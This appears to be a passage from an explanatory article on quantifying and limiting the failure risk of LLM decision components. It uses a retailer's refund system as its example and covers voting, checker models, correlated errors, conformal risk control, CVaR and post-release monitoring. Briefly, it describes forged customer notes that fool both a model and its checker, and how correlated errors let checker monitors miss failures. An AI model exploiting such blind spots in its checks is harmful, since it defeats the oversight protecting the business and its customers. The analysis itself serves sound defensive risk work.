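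Another option is to act only when repeated runs agree and send the other cases to a person. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* tested this by scoring how similar the outputs were. At a strict threshold with three runs per case, the system handled 51.7% of cases automatically and made seven errors on them. With ten runs, it handled 46.3% and made one error in about 250 cases, so the true error rate could still be above 2%. Agreement also can't reveal an error that the component makes every time.

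### Studies that repeat the same decision

How much voting helps depends on how p(x) varies between inputs. A few recent studies give some idea of this variation for consequential decisions. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted whether 2,258 third-year students at a Chinese university would reach the screening threshold on a depression questionnaire, using their age, sex and answers to other questionnaires. When the predictions were repeated for each student, a GPT model gave inconsistent results for 23.6% of students and a Gemini model for 1.5%.

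The two models were almost equally accurate on an earlier group of students, scoring 0.732 and 0.730 on a measure that weights positive and negative cases equally. Setting the temperature to zero did not clearly eliminate the GPT model's inconsistency in a subset of 400 students. Gemini's prediction never changed for 98.5% of students, so a vote across runs would have given the same answer for them as a single run, right or wrong. The study used old records, and reaching the threshold is not a diagnosis.

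*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* examined treatment recommendations for 107 patients with cancers of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts. The researchers asked each model about each case four times. On average, later recommendations differed from the first in 12.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% for GPT-5.2, 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% for GPT-4o. A more consistent model did not necessarily agree with doctors more often. Gemini 3 Pro matched the decision of the hospital's specialist team in 67.3% of cases and GPT-4o in 72.9%, a difference of only six patients.

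*LLM Output Drift* (2025) gives the example of a bank that must show regulators that identical customers receive identical credit decisions. The paper reports 480 runs on financial tasks, 16 under each condition. Two small models, Granite-3-8B and Qwen2.5:7B, gave identical outputs every time at temperature zero, while only 12.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's outputs were identical. The 12.5% figure may overstate the problem, since outputs can differ in wording but give the same decision. Sixteen identical outputs are weak evidence of consistency, since a model that gave a different output 17% of the time would still pass this test one time in 20.

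### Adding a checker

The retailer could have a second model check each decision instead of rerunning the same component. Suppose the component fails once in 10,000 requests and the checker misses 1% of failures. If the misses are independent of what caused the failure, the combined failure rate is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of the failures share a cause that the checker always misses, such as a style of forged note that deceives both models. The combined failure rate is

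0.0001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0000109

This is about eleven in a million. If the checker missed only a tenth as many of the other failures, the figure would fall only to about ten in a million. The retailer might not notice the problem, because a test with planted failures would give an estimated miss rate of 1% if none of the planted failures had the shared cause.

Evidence suggests that different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model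 graded others, it tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. People often disagree about these questions, so the correlation may be lower on tasks with clearer answers.

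Majority voting did worse than the best single model in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). The best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, and the majority vote was correct on 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting can't identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

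Even an accurate pairwise correlation doesn't determine how often three or more models fail together. Suppose three models each fail on 1% of inputs, and each pair fails together on 0.1%. If these joint failures all happen on the same inputs, all three models fail on 0.1% of inputs, and a majority vote fails on the same 0.1%. If each pair fails together on different inputs, the three never all fail at once, but the majority vote fails on 0.3%.

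Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failures directly. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No voting or selection method could have answered those 17 problems correctly, since none of the models did. However, an incorrect answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

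These studies measured common errors, mostly on test questions, so they don't show how often models share failures that occur once in 10,000 runs. The retailer would need to test the checker on real failures of its own component. It could also use a different kind of check, such as the conventional block on large payments, which doesn't read the customer's message, so a forged note can't affect it.

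### Thresholds and prompts with a statistical guarantee

Suppose the retailer has a score for how risky each decision is. It could pay refunds automatically when the score is at or below a threshold, τ, and send the rest to staff. Conformal risk control chooses the threshold from a calibration set of n past cases with known outcomes. *CORA* (2026) applies the method to agents that operate phone apps. If each harmful automatic action has a loss of at most 1, it takes the highest threshold for which

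(total loss in the calibration set + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The limit α is the highest acceptable rate of harm. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next case is a failure. With 999 calibration cases and a limit of 1%, the retailer could use the highest threshold that lets through no more than nine failures.

A limit of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 cases, even if none of the automatic decisions among them failed. If the number of cases, n, is smaller, 1/(n + 1) alone exceeds the limit, so no threshold qualifies.

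This guarantee is weaker than a 95% upper limit because it keeps the failure rate at or below α only on average over all the calibration sets the retailer might have drawn. The rate for one particular threshold can be higher. By the rule of three, 9,999 automatic decisions without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 3,300.

Prompt risk control applies a similar idea to the instructions that a developer gives a model. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, describe four steps:

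1. Write a set of candidate prompts and run the model with each of them on a validation set.
2. Score every output for loss, such as toxicity.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the chosen risk measure for each prompt, and discard the prompts whose limit is too high.
4. Choose the most useful of the remaining prompts.

In one experiment, the researchers compared 20 prompts for a chatbot on 3,500 user queries. They wanted 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of outputs would have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness did not meet this requirement on new queries, but the prompt chosen by the method did. The guarantee does not limit how toxic the other 7.5% of outputs could be.

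Covering more of the tail takes much more data. The largest observed loss is a 95% upper limit on a quantile only if the sample has at least a 95% chance of containing a loss at or beyond that quantile. The table shows the minimum number of cases for one prompt.

| Share of outputs within the limit | Minimum number of cases |
|---|---|
| 92.5% | 39 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

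If the retailer compared 20 prompts and divided the 5% chance of error equally between them, it would need about twice as many cases.

Estimating conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases, requires still more data and a maximum possible loss. Suppose a refund can lose at most $10,000 and the largest loss in a calibration set of n cases is $100. With 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of all requests lose more than $100, but each of those could lose $10,000. The upper limit on the average loss in the worst 0.1% of requests is then about $10,000 with 3,000 calibration cases, $1,090 with 30,000 and $199 with 300,000.

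Published tests have covered much less extreme parts of the tail than this. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) controlled the CVaR of toxicity by generating new responses until an automatic score fell below a calibrated threshold. They used 10,000 prompts, 60% of them for calibration, and the smallest tail they considered was the worst 10%. They used a second toxicity model in place of human raters. The method kept the CVaR within the chosen limits in these tests, but its guarantee holds only as the calibration set becomes very large.

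That guarantee can fail with small calibration sets. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested the same method with 200 calibration cases on the worst 20% of losses in three tasks, including finding tumours in medical images. It met the limit in about 84% of trials, against a target of 90%. Their own method met it in 93% to 96%. The sorted calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into intervals, and every way of distributing the new losses among these intervals is equally likely. Their method uses this fact and treats each new loss as if it were at the top of its interval. Older methods met the limit in every trial but were much more cautious, which for the retailer would mean sending more refunds to staff than necessary.

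The number of rare events in a calibration set can matter, as well as the set's size. *Reaching the Tail* (2026) kept the size at 254 and increased the number of months with rare events from 0 to 16. The share of outcomes that fell within the predicted range rose from 81.5% to 89.2% for the current month and from 62.7% to 67.8% for predictions six months ahead. The share did not change for predictions one or three months ahead.

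All of these guarantees assume that the calibration cases resemble future ones. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), which extends conformal risk control to CVaR, requires losses to be exchangeable, meaning that the order of past and future cases carries no information. It also requires them to be monotone, meaning that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. Customers who learn which requests the component pays automatically, and then send more of them, would violate exchangeability.

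Zollo and colleagues extended their method to known changes in the inputs by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. For a set of deliberately harmful queries, the ordinary upper limit on the median toxicity score was 0.00078, slightly below the true value of 0.00083. The adjusted limit was 0.0154, which was correct but almost 19 times the true value. The adjustment can't help with a kind of input that never appears in the calibration set.

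### When expected loss is enough

Expected loss is a good guide when there are many separate losses and the organisation can absorb each of them. If two components have the same average loss, a large retailer could treat them as equally costly, even if one often refunds $1 too much and the other rarely refunds $1,000 too much. An organisation can also add expected losses across products and years, and easily compare them with the cost of prevention. If a $60,000 review would halve an expected loss of $50,000, the retailer would lose money by paying for it.

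In medicine, expected loss requires a judgment about how much worse one error is than another. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, study the choice of whether to send a patient to an emergency department. If missing an emergency is R times as costly as an unnecessary referral, the expected loss is lowest when the model refers every patient whose probability of an emergency is above

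1/(R + 1)

For an R of 5, the threshold is about 17%. For an R of 10, it is about 9%.

The researchers reanalysed a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, on 576 written cases, of which 64 were emergencies. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of the other patients. Three newer models caught 94–100% of emergencies but wrongly referred 12–28% of the others. Even a model with the worst figure in each range would have a lower expected loss than ChatGPT Health if R were above about 3.1. But if only 1% of patients had emergencies, R would have to be above about 39. The ranking depends on R and on the share of patients who have emergencies.

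Most models do not state the cost ratio they use, so Yamin and colleagues inferred it by comparing each model's probability estimates with its decisions. They found that the ratio varied considerably between models and reasoning settings. An organisation that changes models may therefore change its policy without knowing it. Stating the ratio in the prompt moved capable models in the intended direction, though the Claude models moved less than requested.

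### When the tail should govern

The argument for a tail measure is strongest when one bad outcome could bankrupt the organisation or cause irreversible harm. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that in triage, one catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms. Expected loss can reflect this by weighting misses much more heavily than false alarms, but the result may be too uncertain to use. If a failure would cost $1 billion and its probability per decision is between zero and one in 100,000, the expected loss per decision is between zero and $10,000. The average also matters less when each patient bears the whole harm of a failure, because other patients' good results don't compensate for it.

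Failures with a shared cause are another reason to look at the tail. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone publishes a successful forged note and customers copy it, costing the retailer $1 million. This adds only $20,000 to the expected yearly loss, but the average loss in the worst 2% of years is now over $1 million. The retailer has to calculate this CVaR for the whole year's losses, because the CVaR for a single request would not show that thousands of requests could fail together.

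CVaR needs more data, and it ignores losses outside the chosen tail, so small errors could accumulate without affecting it. A sensible rule is to set a limit on tail losses, then choose the option with the lowest expected loss among those that meet it. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without human approval. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but not if its decisions take effect immediately.

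### Revising the estimate after release

Once the component is in use, every decision can add to the evidence, but only if someone looks for failures, because customers who receive too much money rarely complain.

The definition of failure can make the search easier. If a failure is a refund that exceeds what the policy allows by more than $500, only refunds above $500 can be failures. If 1% of requests lead to refunds that large, staff can find every such failure by checking 20,000 requests a year instead of 2 million.

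Suppose they find four failures in the first 500,000 decisions, including those caught before payment. With the three from the original test, that makes seven failures in 800,000 runs, or about one in 114,000. The 95% interval for the expected yearly loss narrows from $10,000–$146,000 to about $18,000–$90,000.

If they instead find 20 failures, the retailer should use the new data rather than combine the two sets of results. If the failure rate were the same in the test and in use, there would be only a 1% chance of 20 or more of the 23 failures occurring after release, so something has probably changed. The new data give a failure rate of one in 25,000 and an expected loss of $200,000 a year.

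The retailer also needs a rule for when to investigate, such as four or more failures in one week. At 2 million requests a year and a failure rate of one in 100,000, that would happen by chance about once in 30 years. If the rate rose to one in 10,000, each week would have a 53% chance of triggering an investigation. A daily limit on total automatic refunds would reduce the loss in the meantime.

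*A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* warns that model updates can change the answers to identical prompts and are not always visible to users. To help detect changes made by its supplier, the retailer can run a fixed set of requests every day and compare the results with earlier ones. A clear change would be a reason to repeat the full test. But a few hundred unchanged answers would not show that a failure rate of one in 100,000 had stayed the same.
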